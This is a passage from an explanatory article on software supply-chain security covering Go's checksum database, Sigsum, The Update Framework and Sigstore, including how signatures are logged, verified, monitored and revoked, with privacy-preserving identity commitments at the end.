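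Valsorda's *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules* describes a fake copy of BoltDB, a database package. The attacker published it with malicious code, waited until Go's servers had stored that version, and then replaced the code on GitHub with innocent code. Anyone who read the code on GitHub saw nothing wrong, while the go command continued to install the malicious original. Go's checksum database had kept the version from changing, as intended.

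Authors therefore have to look for versions they did not publish. They can subscribe to GopherWatch, a free service by Lukkien that reads the log and emails them when a new version of a chosen module appears, typically within 30 minutes. A version usually enters the log when someone first requests it, so the first victim may already have downloaded the malicious code by the time the author gets the email.

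An author also needs to know whether an expected version has the right contents, since someone at GitHub or Google could have altered it on the way to the database. Esra-Al (2024), in *cmd/go*, proposed a command that compares the author's own copy with the recorded hash. Valsorda supported the proposal in the discussion, saying that Go had ways to monitor for unexpected entries but no way to check an entry's contents, which he called "a significant gap". Go's developers accepted the proposal in March 2025.

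At least one outsider checks the whole database. According to *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025), the developer of the certificate monitor Cert Spotter has run an auditor, Source Spotter, since 2020. It looks for inconsistent versions of the log and for any module version with more than one hash. The database now also covers the Go compiler and its tools, and by October 2025 Source Spotter had rebuilt 2,672 published versions of these from source code, with matching results every time.

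### Signed hashes in Sigsum

Unlike Go's database, Sigsum's log contains authors' signatures. According to Möller, each entry consists of the 32-byte hash of a file, a 64-byte signature, and a 32-byte hash of the public key that verifies the signature. The log does not store the file, its name or the signer's name.

To monitor the log, the oceanographers hash their public key, look for entries that contain that hash, and compare those entries with the signatures they meant to make. Outsiders can use the same entries to check a project's claim that it makes no secret releases. For example, Sigsum describes someone asking why a signature in the log matches no release on the project's website.

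Sigsum logs a hash of the public key rather than the key itself so that nobody takes an unknown key from the log and trusts it by mistake. Users must therefore get the developer's key some other way. An attacker who persuades a user to trust a different key can sign with that key, and the developer won't find those signatures by searching the log for their own key. Sigsum's early design explicitly leaves key management to other projects.

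The entries also contain less information than certificates. A tax declaration and a Debian package look alike in the log, so the team can see that someone used its key but has to find the file to learn what was signed. In return, the log reveals little about its users, and nobody can fill it with illegal or offensive material.

Before releasing a file, a Sigsum signer waits until the entry is in the log and witnesses have countersigned the checkpoint. The Sigsum project estimated that this would take up to ten minutes. The signer then distributes proof of both steps with the file, and the user's software can check it without contacting the log. The monitoring tools have matured more slowly. Debian's *sigsum-monitor*, a manual page for the project's own monitor, warns that the program is unfinished, does not verify the witnesses' signatures and saves no state between runs.

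### The Update Framework

A log may expose a malicious release only after a user has installed it, and the alert may go to someone else. The Update Framework (TUF), which engineers began developing in 2009, is instead designed to make the user's software refuse the release.

The designers had two recent break-ins in mind. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) recounts how intruders reached the signing servers of two Linux distributions, Fedora and Red Hat, in 2008. At Red Hat, they signed several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, and Red Hat had no secure way to make users' machines stop trusting those files. Fedora issued a new key but signed it with the old one, which the intruders might have had. In both systems, a single key was enough to authorise installing anything on users' machines.

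TUF divides this authority among four roles, each of which signs its own file. TUF's *Roles and metadata* describes the roles, and the TUF specification recommends how to store their keys.

| Role | What its signed file contains | Where to keep its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many of them must sign | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file that users may install | Offline |
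| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file | Online, for frequent automatic signing |

A role's threshold is the number of different keys that must sign its file. The targets role can delegate authority over some files to other people. For example, a package repository could delegate the tide-gauge package to the three oceanographers and require signatures from any two of them. If a thief took the key from one oceanographer's laptop and signed a malicious release, the harbour's software would reject the release because it lacked a second signature.

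Every signed file also has an expiry date. An attacker who controls the network could otherwise keep sending the harbour last year's files, so that it never learns of a security fix. TUF calls this a freeze attack. TUF clients also reject files with lower version numbers than they have already seen. This prevents a rollback attack, where the attacker offers an old version with known flaws as an update. The timestamp role has to sign a new file regularly even if nothing has changed. In Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a developer calls these signatures "heartbeats" and considers them by far the most controversial part of TUF, because they guard against a fairly narrow threat.

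If one of the oceanographers loses a laptop, the repository signs a new targets file that replaces the stolen key, and clients stop trusting the old key once they receive the file. Replacing root keys takes more care because clients must be sure the new keys are genuine. The new root file must meet the signature thresholds of both the old and new sets of keys. If the old threshold is two and the new one is three, the file needs two signatures from the old set and three from the new. A computer that has been switched off for years downloads each root file it missed, in order, and checks each one.

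An attacker who can stop new files from reaching users can delay a revocation until the old files expire. If someone steals enough root keys to meet the threshold, the repository's operators have to distribute new keys by another route, and the specification advises assuming that the attacker has already taken over users' machines.

### The argument over TUF and logs in 2020

By 2020, package repository operators could choose between two quite different designs, transparent logs and The Update Framework (TUF). *Securing the Software Supply Chain* (Valsorda, 2020), a talk given that January, presented Go's log as a model for other languages. A week later, *Contrasting Transparent Logs and The Update Framework* (Kuppusamy and Moore, 2020) argued for TUF, but said that repositories should use both.

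The best argument for the log is that authors don't have to create keys, guard them or replace lost ones, and there is no new account to steal. Cox and Valsorda had estimated that about 3 million versions of Go modules existed in 2019, and a log could cover them all without any author having to change anything. In his later article on Go modules, Valsorda argues that the log gives security comparable to authors' signatures, because authors can check that the recorded hash matches the code they wrote.

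Kuppusamy and Moore objected mainly that a log does not stop anyone from adding a malicious new version. The attacker does not need to break into the log, because Go's server fetches and records any new version that appears at the module's address. Somebody then has to find the malicious version, and they doubted that small projects would have anyone willing to look. They therefore thought that a log's safety depended heavily on a large company such as Google keeping intruders out of the repository. With TUF, a non-profit with a few well-protected offline keys could make clients refuse the malicious version.

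They also thought TUF made it easier to recover from the theft of a key. The public key for Go's log comes with the go command, so replacing it means releasing new software and signing with both keys until enough people have updated. A TUF repository can replace a stolen online key by signing a new file with its offline keys, and existing software will accept the change.

Valsorda's claim of comparable security holds for changes to an existing version, which the go command rejects. For a new version published from a stolen account, the log gives weaker protection than requiring two signatures, because it depends on the author reading the alert in time. But TUF provides the stronger protection only where authors are willing to sign. If the repository signs automatically on their behalf, a thief with an author's account gets the repository's signature too. Kuppusamy and Moore acknowledged that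 TUF alone keeps no permanent history, so an attacker with enough keys could replace or drop packages without users' software detecting it immediately.

They proposed to fill that gap by logging TUF's own files. Each time the repository published a package, it would add the hash of its new timestamp file to a log, and a separate server would keep a copy of everything the repository had ever published. The timestamp file contains the hash of the snapshot file, which can contain the hashes of the targets files, so one short log entry could identify the exact state of the whole repository. Auditors could then see who had published what and when, and detect a repository that gave different files to different users.

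Later systems had another reason to combine TUF with a log. To check a log, a user's software must already have the log's correct public key, and it needs a safe way to replace that key if the matching private key is stolen. TUF provides this but, unlike a log, cannot reveal that a thief has signed in under an author's name. Sigstore uses both, with TUF distributing the keys that verifiers need to check its log and certificates.

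## How Sigstore signs, logs and verifies, from 2021

In the early 2020s, few open-source projects signed their releases, so a log of signatures would have been no use to most of them. The Stack's *Kubernetes standardises on sigstore* quotes the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, as explaining that maintainers had trouble protecting private keys, dealing with stolen ones, and getting public keys and file hashes to users. The three oceanographers, for example, would have had to keep a private key secret for years, tell every user which public key to trust, and send them all a new one if a laptop holding the private key went missing.

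Sigstore's founders wanted to let developers sign files without keeping a key. According to Sigstore's *Research*, Luke Hinds of the software company Red Hat began work in mid-2020 on Rekor, a transparency log of software signatures. Bob Callaway and Dan Lorenc later joined as co-founders, and Sigstore became a Linux Foundation project in March 2021, with Red Hat, Google and Purdue University among its founding members. By then it also included Fulcio, a certificate authority whose certificates last about ten minutes, and Cosign, a program that developers use to sign files and users use to check them.

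Newman, Meyers and Torres-Arias (2022) described the system in *Sigstore*, a security conference paper. They wanted to ask as little as possible of developers, who sign in with existing accounts and use disposable keys. They reported more than 2.2 million signatures, including some on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. Rekor received its millionth entry on 27 December 2021, according to Sigstore's *Celebrating 1,000,000 entries in Rekor*, and Sigstore counted 6 million entries by the time the paper came out in late 2022. Rekor gained 18 million entries in a single week of late 2025, according to Sigstore's *Client statistics*.

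These figures count signatures, not projects. At one point Hinds and Blauzvern reported 46 million signatures since the service's full launch in October 2022, and 22,000 GitHub projects using Sigstore. If those projects made all the signatures, they averaged about 2,000 each, which an automated workflow that signs every build could easily produce. The figures also don't show how many users check what they download. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* acknowledges that if projects sign and nobody verifies, the software supply is no safer.

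### Signing a file

In *Life of a Sigstore signature*, Newman and Salazar followed one real signature through the original design. They changed about 20 lines of Cosign so that it saved the messages it normally sends over encrypted connections. Shortly before midnight (UTC) on 20 October 2022, Newman used the modified version to sign a text file that contained only "hello sigstorecon!".

Cosign opened a browser, and Newman logged in with a Google account. Sigstore runs its own identity provider, Dex, which accepts logins from Google, Microsoft and GitHub and issues its own tokens in a uniform format. Dex issued an OIDC token containing Newman's email address and the original provider, Google. The token was valid for one minute. Its intended audience was Sigstore, so any other service should have rejected it. An automated workflow doesn't need the browser, because a service such as GitHub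 can give it a token directly.

Cosign then generated a key pair in memory. It sent Fulcio the public key, the token, and a signature over the email address, made with the new private key. This signature proved that Newman's computer held the private key. Without it, someone could get a certificate for another developer's public key and claim that developer's signatures as their own.

According to Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*, Fulcio checks a token by looking up the identity provider that issued it, downloading the provider's public keys and verifying the token's signature. It then writes a certificate that contains the signer's public key and identity and the provider's name. A person's identity is an email address, and a GitHub workflow's identity is the address of its file, including the repository and branch. Newman's certificate was valid for ten minutes, from 23:50 until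 midnight.

Before Fulcio hands over a certificate, it records it in a public certificate log, using the same kind of log and the same steps as website certificate authorities. It first submits a precertificate, then embeds the log's signed certificate timestamp (SCT) in the final certificate. Sigstore's *Certificate Transparency Log Information* notes that if the log fails to respond, Fulcio has signed only an unusable precertificate and has nothing to revoke.

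Cosign then signed the file's hash and discarded the private key. It sent Rekor an entry containing the hash, the signature and the certificate, but not the file. Rekor accepted the entry as number 5,526,036 and returned a signed entry timestamp, which is Rekor's signature over the entry, its position in the log and the time. This timestamp is Rekor's promise that the log includes the entry. Rekor also sent an inclusion proof and a checkpoint, which anyone could use to check that promise.

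The signer has to give users this evidence. In 2022, when Cosign signed an ordinary file, it saved only the certificate and signature, and the verifier had to find the matching entry in Rekor. The current format, called a bundle, is a single file that holds the certificate, the signature and the log entry. The oceanographers can publish a bundle next to their forecasting model, and the harbour can check it without contacting Rekor.

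Everyone who signs with a personal account puts an email address on permanent public record. Cosign warns signers about this and asks for their consent, according to *How to Generate a Fulcio Certificate*, a guide from the security company Chainguard.

Sigstore could publish each token next to the signature instead of using Fulcio. It doesn't because some services don't check a token's intended audience and might accept a published one as a login. Newman and Salazar would not publish even their expired token, since software also makes mistakes in checking expiry times. Tokens can also contain private details, such as a postal address or whether the account requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Attackers could use the second detail to find the accounts that are easiest to steal.

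### Evidence of the time

A private key that works for only ten minutes is of little use to a thief. The harbour may download the model months after the certificate has expired, but Chainguard's *Busting 5 Sigstore Myths* explains that the certificate has to be valid when the developer signs, not when the user checks. Developers therefore don't have to keep re-signing their files, as some believe.

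The verifier therefore needs independent evidence of when the developer signed. Otherwise, a thief who recovered the team's discarded private key from a copy of a laptop's memory a year later could sign an altered model and claim to have done so during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

In the original design, Rekor supplies the time. The log entry contains the signature, so the signature must have existed when Rekor logged it. Newman's entry dates from 23:50, within the certificate's ten-minute validity period, so the signature is valid. A thief who used the same key a year later would get an entry with the later date, so Cosign would reject the signature.

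This makes the security of every signature depend on Rekor's clock. Sigstore's specification, *Spec*, says that the time comes from Rekor's internal clock and that outsiders cannot verify it. Sigstore's *Security model* says that Rekor's operator could fake a time within a short window much more easily than over a long period. To exploit this, an attacker would need control of Rekor and a private key that its owner should already have destroyed. The specification recommends that signers also get a timestamp from a separate service.

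### Two logs

The certificate log shows that somebody obtained a certificate in the oceanographers' name, and Rekor shows what they signed with it. Suppose a thief uses the team's token to get a certificate and signs two altered files before it expires. The certificate log gains one entry and Rekor gains two. The team could learn of the theft from the certificate log before the thief signed anything. But to warn users about the altered files, the team needs the files' hashes, which only Rekor records.

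The certificate log also helps detect some signatures that are missing from Rekor. The specification lets signers skip Rekor, for instance to keep a release private, if they get a timestamp from a separate service. A verifier that allows this would also accept a thief's signature that is not in Rekor, but the team could still find the thief's certificate in the certificate log. Fulcio does not search that log for its users, so the team would have to search it themselves or use a monitor.

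### Checking a signature

Once the harbour's software has the model and its bundle, it makes the following checks and stops if any fails. The specification has the software establish the time early because it needs the time to judge the certificate.

1. It gets the public keys of Fulcio, Rekor and the certificate log through TUF, separately from the bundle. If it took the keys from the bundle, an attacker could set up an imitation of Sigstore and supply the imitation's keys.
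2. It checks Rekor's signature on the log entry and reads the time. A thief without Rekor's key cannot make up an entry or change its date.
3. It checks that Fulcio signed the certificate and that the certificate was valid at that time. This stops attackers who write their own certificates, as well as those who steal a key and use it after the ten minutes are over.
4. It checks the SCT, using the certificate log's public key. An attacker who has copied Fulcio's key can make a certificate in any name, but has to submit it to the log to get an SCT, and the owner of the name can find it there.
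5. It checks that the certificate contains the identity and identity provider that the harbour expects. This rejects genuine signatures from the wrong people.
6. It checks that the log entry contains the same signature, certificate and file hash. Without this check, an attacker could take a genuine log entry for another file and attach it to a signature that is not in the log.
7. It checks the signature against the file, using the public key in the certificate. This fails if anyone has altered the file, or if an attacker has copied the team's certificate from the log without having the private key.

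In the original design, checks 2 and 4 rely on the logs' signed promises, as browsers do with website certificates. A verifier with an internet connection can ask the logs for proof of inclusion. Sigstore's Python program now also verifies Rekor's inclusion proof and checkpoint.

### What a valid signature means

If a file passes all seven checks, it was signed by someone who logged in under the expected identity at about the recorded time, provided that nobody has compromised Sigstore or the identity provider. That person may have stolen the login. As Sigstore's threat model explains, passing the checks also doesn't mean that the person should have signed the file or that the file is safe. One of the oceanographers could have signed it against the wishes of the other two, or the whole team could have signed a model without noticing a serious fault.

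Even this limited guarantee depends on check 5, because Fulcio issues a certificate to anyone who can log in. An attacker can use a new Google account to sign an altered model and get a genuine certificate and log entry. If the harbour accepts any valid Sigstore signature, it will accept this one. The team's monitor won't find it, because the log entry is under the attacker's name.

Sigstore advises users to specify the Sigstore instance, the identity provider and the identity. The instance matters because anyone can run a copy of the software, and a badly run copy might issue certificates without checking tokens properly. The provider matters because a certificate for the team's email address is only as reliable as the provider's check that the person logging in controls that address.

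Sigstore gives the example of ristretto, a Java package distributed through Maven Central. The user tells Cosign to expect GitHub's workflow service as the provider and an identity that begins with the address of ristretto's repository. Cosign will then accept a signature from any workflow in that repository, including one an intruder has added. A user who knows the exact workflow and branch can make the rule stricter.

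Users still have to find out which signer's identity to expect. The Python Software Foundation publishes a table that gives the release manager's email address and identity provider for each signed release. Sigstore recommends that every project publish this information somewhere obvious that only trusted people can edit. If users copied the identity from the page where they found a model, an attacker who controlled that page could replace both the model and the identity.

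Sigstore therefore makes the old problem of distributing public keys easier but doesn't remove it. The harbour no longer needs the team's public key, but it does need the team's email address or workflow, and some reason to believe it is the right one. People can recognise an email address, though, and the team can keep the same one after losing a laptop.

### If an attacker controls part of the system

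The paper by Newman and colleagues includes a formal attacker model, and Sigstore's threat model presents a similar analysis. Both cover what an attacker could do after taking over one or more of the parties. The threat model assumes that several monitors read each log and compare what they see. The table below gives its results for six kinds of attack, with some recovery details taken from Sigstore's other advice.

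| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What the logs reveal | How recovery works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | Sign any file that verifiers accept from that account | Certificates and signatures that the account's owner did not make | The identity provider restores the account, and verifiers reject the identity in the meantime |
| An identity provider | Sign as any of the provider's users | Certificates and signatures that those users did not make | The provider repairs the breach, and verifiers can stop accepting its identities |
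| Fulcio | Issue certificates in any name | The false certificates, because verifiers reject unlogged ones | Sigstore withdraws Fulcio's key through TUF |
| The certificate log | Hide certificates, show a split view, or stop Fulcio from issuing certificates | Monitors may notice missing entries or a split view | Sigstore replaces the log's key through TUF |
| Rekor | Change times so that expired certificates seem valid, or deny that genuine signatures exist | Monitors may notice missing entries or a split view | Sigstore replaces Rekor's key through TUF, but an altered log is hard to repair |
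| The root of trust (the TUF keys that authorise all the others) | Replace every service's keys and sign in any name | Monitors may notice the attack | Sigstore's administrators cannot recover unless they regain control of the root |

Sigstore can do least about stolen accounts, because Fulcio and both logs still work correctly when a thief signs with someone else's account. Sigstore recommends that signers protect their accounts with a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, but the OIDC protocol gives it no way to check whether they do.

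Identity providers can fail too, including Sigstore's own. According to Sigstore (2022), Joern Schneeweisz of the software company GitLab reported on 13 June 2022 that Dex had a flaw an attacker could exploit by phishing users. Sigstore put a defence in place that month, before an official fix was available. Dex's developers announced the flaw on 3 October.

Sigstore protects the root of trust most heavily. Five people from different companies and universities hold its keys offline, and at least three must sign any change to the main keys. If someone steals Fulcio's key, the keyholders can tell verifiers to stop trusting it from the date of the theft. Signatures from before that date stay valid, so developers don't have to re-sign all their old releases.

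The threat model also considers attackers who control several parties at once. Sigstore operates Fulcio and both logs, so an intruder who reaches one may be able to reach the others. Someone with the signing keys of all three could create a false certificate, an SCT and a signed entry timestamp without adding anything to either log. A verifier that relied on these signed promises would accept the file, and no monitor could detect the forgery. False certificates issued by an intruder at Fulcio are therefore certain to become public only while the certificate log's key is safe.

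### Revocation and recovery

Nobody can delete an entry from Rekor, even if a thief made it. Fulcio doesn't revoke certificates and relies on their expiry instead. Chainguard, whose chief executive is Sigstore's co-founder Dan Lorenc, calls this implicit revocation and considers it more reliable than announcing which certificates to distrust. Expiry stops a thief from using a stolen key later, but a signature that the thief made and logged within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime will keep passing the checks for as long as verifiers accept the team's identity.

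To revoke a signature, users have to change their own rules for what to accept. Sigstore's *Don't Panic* explains how, using the example of an organisation that runs its programs on Amazon's servers, where a gatekeeping program accepts only software signed by one of two developers. A thief takes over one developer's account and gets a malicious program past the gatekeeper.

The organisation first removes that developer from the gatekeeper's list so that the thief cannot install anything else. Because the malicious program may still be running, the organisation then replaces everything with fresh builds. This is the safest course, but it may interrupt service. Any program that only the removed developer had signed will fail the check until somebody else signs it.

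The log is most useful when the organisation investigates the theft. Searching Rekor for the developer's email address returns every signature in that name, with its time and the file's hash. The developer can pick out those they did not make and estimate when the theft took place. The gatekeeper rejects unlogged signatures, so every usable signature the thief made is on the list.

Once the developer has recovered the account, the organisation can accept signatures from it again, whereas a stolen long-lived key would have to be replaced. But the thief's signatures carry the same identity, and Rekor logged them while their certificates were valid, so they will pass again too. The organisation therefore has to blocklist the malicious files' hashes before it restores the developer to the gatekeeper's list.

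A session at KubeCon + CloudNativeCon (2025), a software conference, covered the same problem. Its organisers noted that most people would rather recover a stolen identity than abandon it, even though the thief's entries will stay in Rekor under the victim's name.

This works well for an organisation with one gatekeeper and a short list of trusted developers, and Sigstore acknowledges that its example is an easy case. The oceanographers do not control the software that checks their model. If a thief signs an altered copy, the oceanographers can find its hash in Rekor, but they cannot add it to a blocklist at the harbour or anywhere else.

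## Watching the log for misuse of an identity

Rekor does not notify the oceanographers when a new entry carries their name, so someone has to check the log for such entries. Sigstore provides a program for this, rekor-monitor, which a team can run on its own computer or as a scheduled workflow on GitHub. Sigstore's manual for the program, *Rekor Log Monitor*, recommends running it every hour.

### How a monitor finds an entry

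Each run goes roughly as follows.

1. The monitor loads the checkpoint it saved last time and fetches the log's current one.
2. It checks a consistency proof between the two. If the proof fails, someone has changed or removed old entries, and the monitor raises an alarm about the log itself.
3. It downloads the entries that the log has gained since the last run.
4. It takes the certificate from each entry and checks that Fulcio, or another authority the team trusts, signed it.
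5. It compares the identity in the certificate with the names the team is watching for.
6. It reports any matches by email or by opening an issue (a ticket) on GitHub, and saves the new checkpoint for next time.

The monitor reports routine signatures as well as unauthorised ones, so someone on the team has to check the matches against the team's records, as *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) describes.

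The team gives the monitor its signing identities as text patterns. Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* shows patterns for email addresses, identity providers and the build files named in a certificate. For signers who use a long-lived key instead of certificates, the monitor can also search for the key's fingerprint.

These patterns need to be at least as broad as the rules in users' software. Suppose the harbour accepts signatures from any workflow in the team's repository, while the monitor looks only for the usual release workflow. If an intruder adds a second workflow and signs a file with it, the harbour will accept the file but the monitor will skip the log entry. The same thing can happen if the monitor looks for the team's email address only with Google as the identity provider, while some users accept the address from any provider.

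### What changed in 2025

Projects had been signing with Sigstore for years by 2025, but rekor-monitor was still unfinished. That year its developers asked the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body that funds shared security work, for $96,000 to cover 320 hours of work. The request, OpenSSF's *Sigstore Transparency Log Monitoring*, described the program as not ready for production and said its maintainers had no time to develop it. It also said that monitoring is the main benefit of the log over traditional signing.

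Trail of Bits made the improvements and described them in December 2025. One was the certificate check in step 4. Rekor also accepts entries with certificates from private authorities, which anyone can set up. According to a discussion on Sigstore's code site, a stranger could issue a certificate in someone else's name, upload it and set off that person's monitor. Users' software would reject the certificate, so the alert would be a false alarm. The monitor can now ignore such certificates.

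Trail of Bits also added support for Rekor v2, a redesigned log that Sigstore released in October 2025, and for fetching the log's public keys through TUF. Sigstore closes the current v2 log and starts another at a new address about every six months, according to its *rekor tiles*. Without TUF, someone would have to give every monitor the new log's key by hand. Finally, Trail of Bits made the GitHub workflow ready for general use, so anyone with a GitHub repository can run a monitor.

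The official documentation on identity monitoring is out of date. Sigstore's *Rekor*, still online in August 2026, describes the feature as "a work in progress" that supports only some identities and types of log entry. According to the December 2024 manual, the monitor matched only the certificate's main name field, read only one type of entry, and began at the latest checkpoint without searching older entries. The later guide shows patterns for other fields and lets users choose which entries to scan, so the first and last limits no longer hold. The monitor probably reads more types of entry now, since Trail of Bits gives attestations for Python packages as a main use, but its article does not list the types. A team can check whether the monitor covers its signatures by signing a harmless file in its usual way and waiting for the alert.

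### Keeping up with the log

A monitor also has to read entries faster than other people add them. NVIDIA's developers wanted to watch for misuse of the identity that signs releases of AICR, one of the company's software projects. The original Rekor's search index cannot look up a workflow's identity, and AICR's releases have no email address or permanent key to search for instead. The developers would therefore have had to read every entry. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that their scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew, so an hour's entries would have taken about two days to read.

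Rekor v2 has no search index, but it serves entries in files of 256, which a monitor can download in bulk. NVIDIA found that reading entries this way was about a hundred times faster, fast enough for one program to keep up with the log. The two rough figures imply that an hour's entries take about half an hour to read. AICR therefore records its signatures in Rekor v2, although most other projects' tools still used the original log by default.

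Even after the move to the new log, a thief with AICR's identity could still log a signature in the original Rekor, where NVIDIA found monitoring impractical. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* confirms that the original log will continue to run, and NVIDIA's verification program accepts entries from both. Monitoring Fulcio's certificate log avoids this problem, because Fulcio's log records the certificate whichever log the thief uses for the signature. Rekor-monitor can now read the certificate log too. When the developers applied for funding in 2025, they knew of no monitor that read it and matched its entries with Rekor's.

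Operators of website certificate logs sometimes cause similar delays by limiting how fast each internet address can read. In April 2025, *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (Westerbaan, 2025) reported a monitor reading about 70 entries a second from a log that was growing by about 120 a second, with a backlog of about 100 million entries. At those rates, the backlog would have grown by more than four million entries a day, and the monitor might have taken weeks to reach a false certificate issued that week.

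### How long a warning takes

The timeline below uses the earlier example of a thief who signs an altered forecasting model at 2:14 a.m. It assumes that the entry appears in the log within a minute, that the monitor starts on the hour and takes half an hour to read the new entries, and that the team sleeps until 8 a.m. It also assumes that the team then takes half an hour to confirm that none of its members made the release, and that the website hosting the model takes an hour to remove it.

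| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:14 | The thief signs the altered model and publishes it |
| 02:15 | The entry appears in the log |
| 03:00 | The hourly run starts |
| 03:30 | The monitor sends an alert |
| 08:00 | An oceanographer reads it |
| 08:30 | The team confirms that the release is false |
| 09:30 | The website removes the model |

The altered model is online for 7 hours and 16 minutes, six of them after the alert. Running the monitor every five minutes would trigger the alert more than an hour earlier, but the model would still come down at 9:30 because everyone is asleep. If somebody were on call and read the alert within 15 minutes, the model would come down at 5:15. With both changes, it would be online for just under two hours.

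The benefit also depends on how soon someone else would have noticed the altered model. Suppose 100 people an hour download it. If it would otherwise have stayed online for ten days, the alert cuts downloads from 24,000 to about 730. But if a security company finds it and has it removed after three hours, 300 people download it with or without the team's monitor. The alert then comes too late to protect anyone from that file, though it still shows the team that someone has its login.

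The team should also assume that a thief who has stopped signing could start again. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, one stolen token was enough to forge signatures indefinitely until Sigstore's developers fixed a flaw in November 2026.

### When the thief uses the real workflow

If an intruder gets a malicious change into the oceanographers' repository and starts the team's own release workflow, GitHub gives the workflow a genuine token, and Fulcio issues a certificate with the usual repository, workflow and branch. The log entry then matches the team's pattern, just as a real release's would. Some package repositories also accept the workflow's identity as permission to publish, which is called trusted publishing. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a compromised workflow can then publish a malicious release as well as sign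 it.

The only thing wrong with this entry is that the team did not intend the release, so the team needs a record of the releases it intends. The release workflow can't write that record, because it would add the intruder's release too. Two of the oceanographers could agree on each release beforehand and write down the version number and the commit, an identifier for the exact state of the source code. An attestation about how a file was built normally includes the commit, so the team can compare it with the one they approved. The comparison won't help if the intruder hides the change well enough for the team to approve it.

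Keeping such a record is practical for a project with a release every month or two. A project that signs a build every night would get 365 alerts a year for legitimate signatures, and people stop reading alerts that are nearly always harmless. Such noise was one reason Cloudflare overlooked the certificates for 1.1.1.1. One solution is to sign nightly builds with a separate workflow and tell users to reject that workflow's signatures on releases. The release workflow then makes few enough signatures for a person to check each one.

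### Where the monitor runs

The GitHub workflow makes rekor-monitor easy to set up, but if it runs in the team's own account, anyone who breaks into that account could turn off the schedule, edit the patterns or close the issue before anyone reads it. Sigstore's example setup also includes an access token that can change files in the repository that receives the alerts. If the team used its main repository for this, an attacker who stole the token could change files there.

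A false release usually leaves other traces, such as a new release page or build records, but Trail of Bits warns that attackers can hide them. Attackers cannot remove the entry from Rekor, so a monitor run from an account with a different login and owner will still find it.

The team also needs to know if the monitor has stopped. The GitHub workflow keeps its saved checkpoint for 14 days by default. If the workflow is off for longer than that, it loses the checkpoint. If it still behaves as the 2024 manual describes, it would then restart from the log's newest checkpoint and never search the entries added since the lost one. Signing a test file every week would reveal a stopped monitor, because the expected alert would not arrive.

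A hosted service would spare small teams most of this. Go module authors already have one, GopherWatch. In December 2025, Trail of Bits described an equivalent for Sigstore as a possible next step. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 Sigstore* (2026) reported that work on the service's website had started with OpenSSF funding, and that an early version of the code, rekor-watch, was public. The service does not appear to have launched yet.

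### Is anyone watching?

No one seems to have published a count of the projects that monitor their identities. The log cannot supply one because it does not record who reads it. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, October 2025) introduced a searchable copy of Rekor that lets researchers count signatures by month or by build service, but it does not show who reads the log either.

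According to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, Purdue University runs a monitor that checks the log's consistency, meaning that nobody has altered or removed old entries. This protects everyone who uses the log, but it would not alert the oceanographers to a new entry in their name. Red Hat includes rekor-monitor in a product for companies that run private logs, but there it checks only consistency, and customers have to switch it on.

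The best evidence about practice comes from interviews that Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) conducted with 17 security practitioners at 13 companies for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*. Thirteen of the practitioners said their organisations used Sigstore. Eight used Rekor, though three of those were still trying it out. Three practitioners named the log as an advantage of Sigstore, but the interviewees said very little about monitoring Rekor or Fulcio's certificate log, or about witnesses. One, a senior manager at a company that sells security tools, complained about the effort of monitoring.

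Kalu and colleagues suggest that practitioners either have not started using monitors or do not realise how much the system depends on them. The evidence for this is thin. The interviewers asked which parts of Sigstore each team used and what problems it had, so someone whose monitor worked well might not have mentioned it. The researchers also tried to check their findings with a survey, but after five months they had only seven responses complete enough to analyse. But they recruited interviewees through conference organisers and a software-security steering committee, so the interviewees probably knew more about transparency logs than most developers do. If few of them mentioned monitoring, it is unlikely to be common among volunteer package maintainers.

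Some companies avoided the log altogether. One interviewee's organisation checks software on networks with no internet connection and saw little value in a log entry that it could not verify there. Six people had concerns about Rekor, and five of them mentioned privacy, mainly the risk of exposing information about company software in a public record.

### Email addresses in a permanent record

Individual developers worry about privacy because the log exposes their email addresses to marketers and to anyone who wants to harass them or pressure them into handing over control of a package. Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2023) report in *Speranza* that proposals to add Sigstore to RubyGems and Crates.io, the package repositories for Ruby and Rust, stalled partly because of such concerns.

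Signing through an automated workflow keeps email addresses out of the log, but that doesn't help people who sign from their own computers or want to keep their repository private.

Merrill and colleagues replace each email address with a commitment, which mixes the identity with a random number. The same identity produces a different commitment each time, and nobody can work back from the commitment to the identity without the random number. A plain hash of the address would hide less, because anyone with a list of likely addresses could hash them all and look for matches. Even if nobody guessed the address, the same hash would appear on everything the developer signed and link those signatures.

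In their system, Speranza, the package repository knows who may sign each package but publishes only a commitment to that person's identity. When the developer logs in to sign, the certificate authority puts a second commitment in the certificate. The developer then has to prove that both contain the same identity. In simplified form, with g and h as fixed public values and r₁ and r₂ as the random numbers:

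```
repository's commitment    C1 = g^identity × h^r₁
certificate's commitment   C2 = g^identity × h^r₂

C1 ÷ C2 = h^(r₁ − r₂)
```

If the identities are the same, they cancel out and leave only a power of h. The developer knows r₁ and r₂, so can prove they know the exponent without revealing it or the identity. If the identities differ, a power of g remains, and nobody can feasibly produce the proof. The harbour's software can therefore check that an authorised person signed the package without learning who it was. Merrill and colleagues found that signing and checking each took less than a millisecond, and that the software had to download only about two kilobytes to learn who could sign a package.

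But the random numbers that hide developers' names from strangers also prevent developers from finding their own names in the log. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that people "can no longer monitor for every time their identity is used". Outside monitors would instead watch the repository's public record for unexpected changes to the list of people who may sign each package, which would expose an intruder who added themselves.

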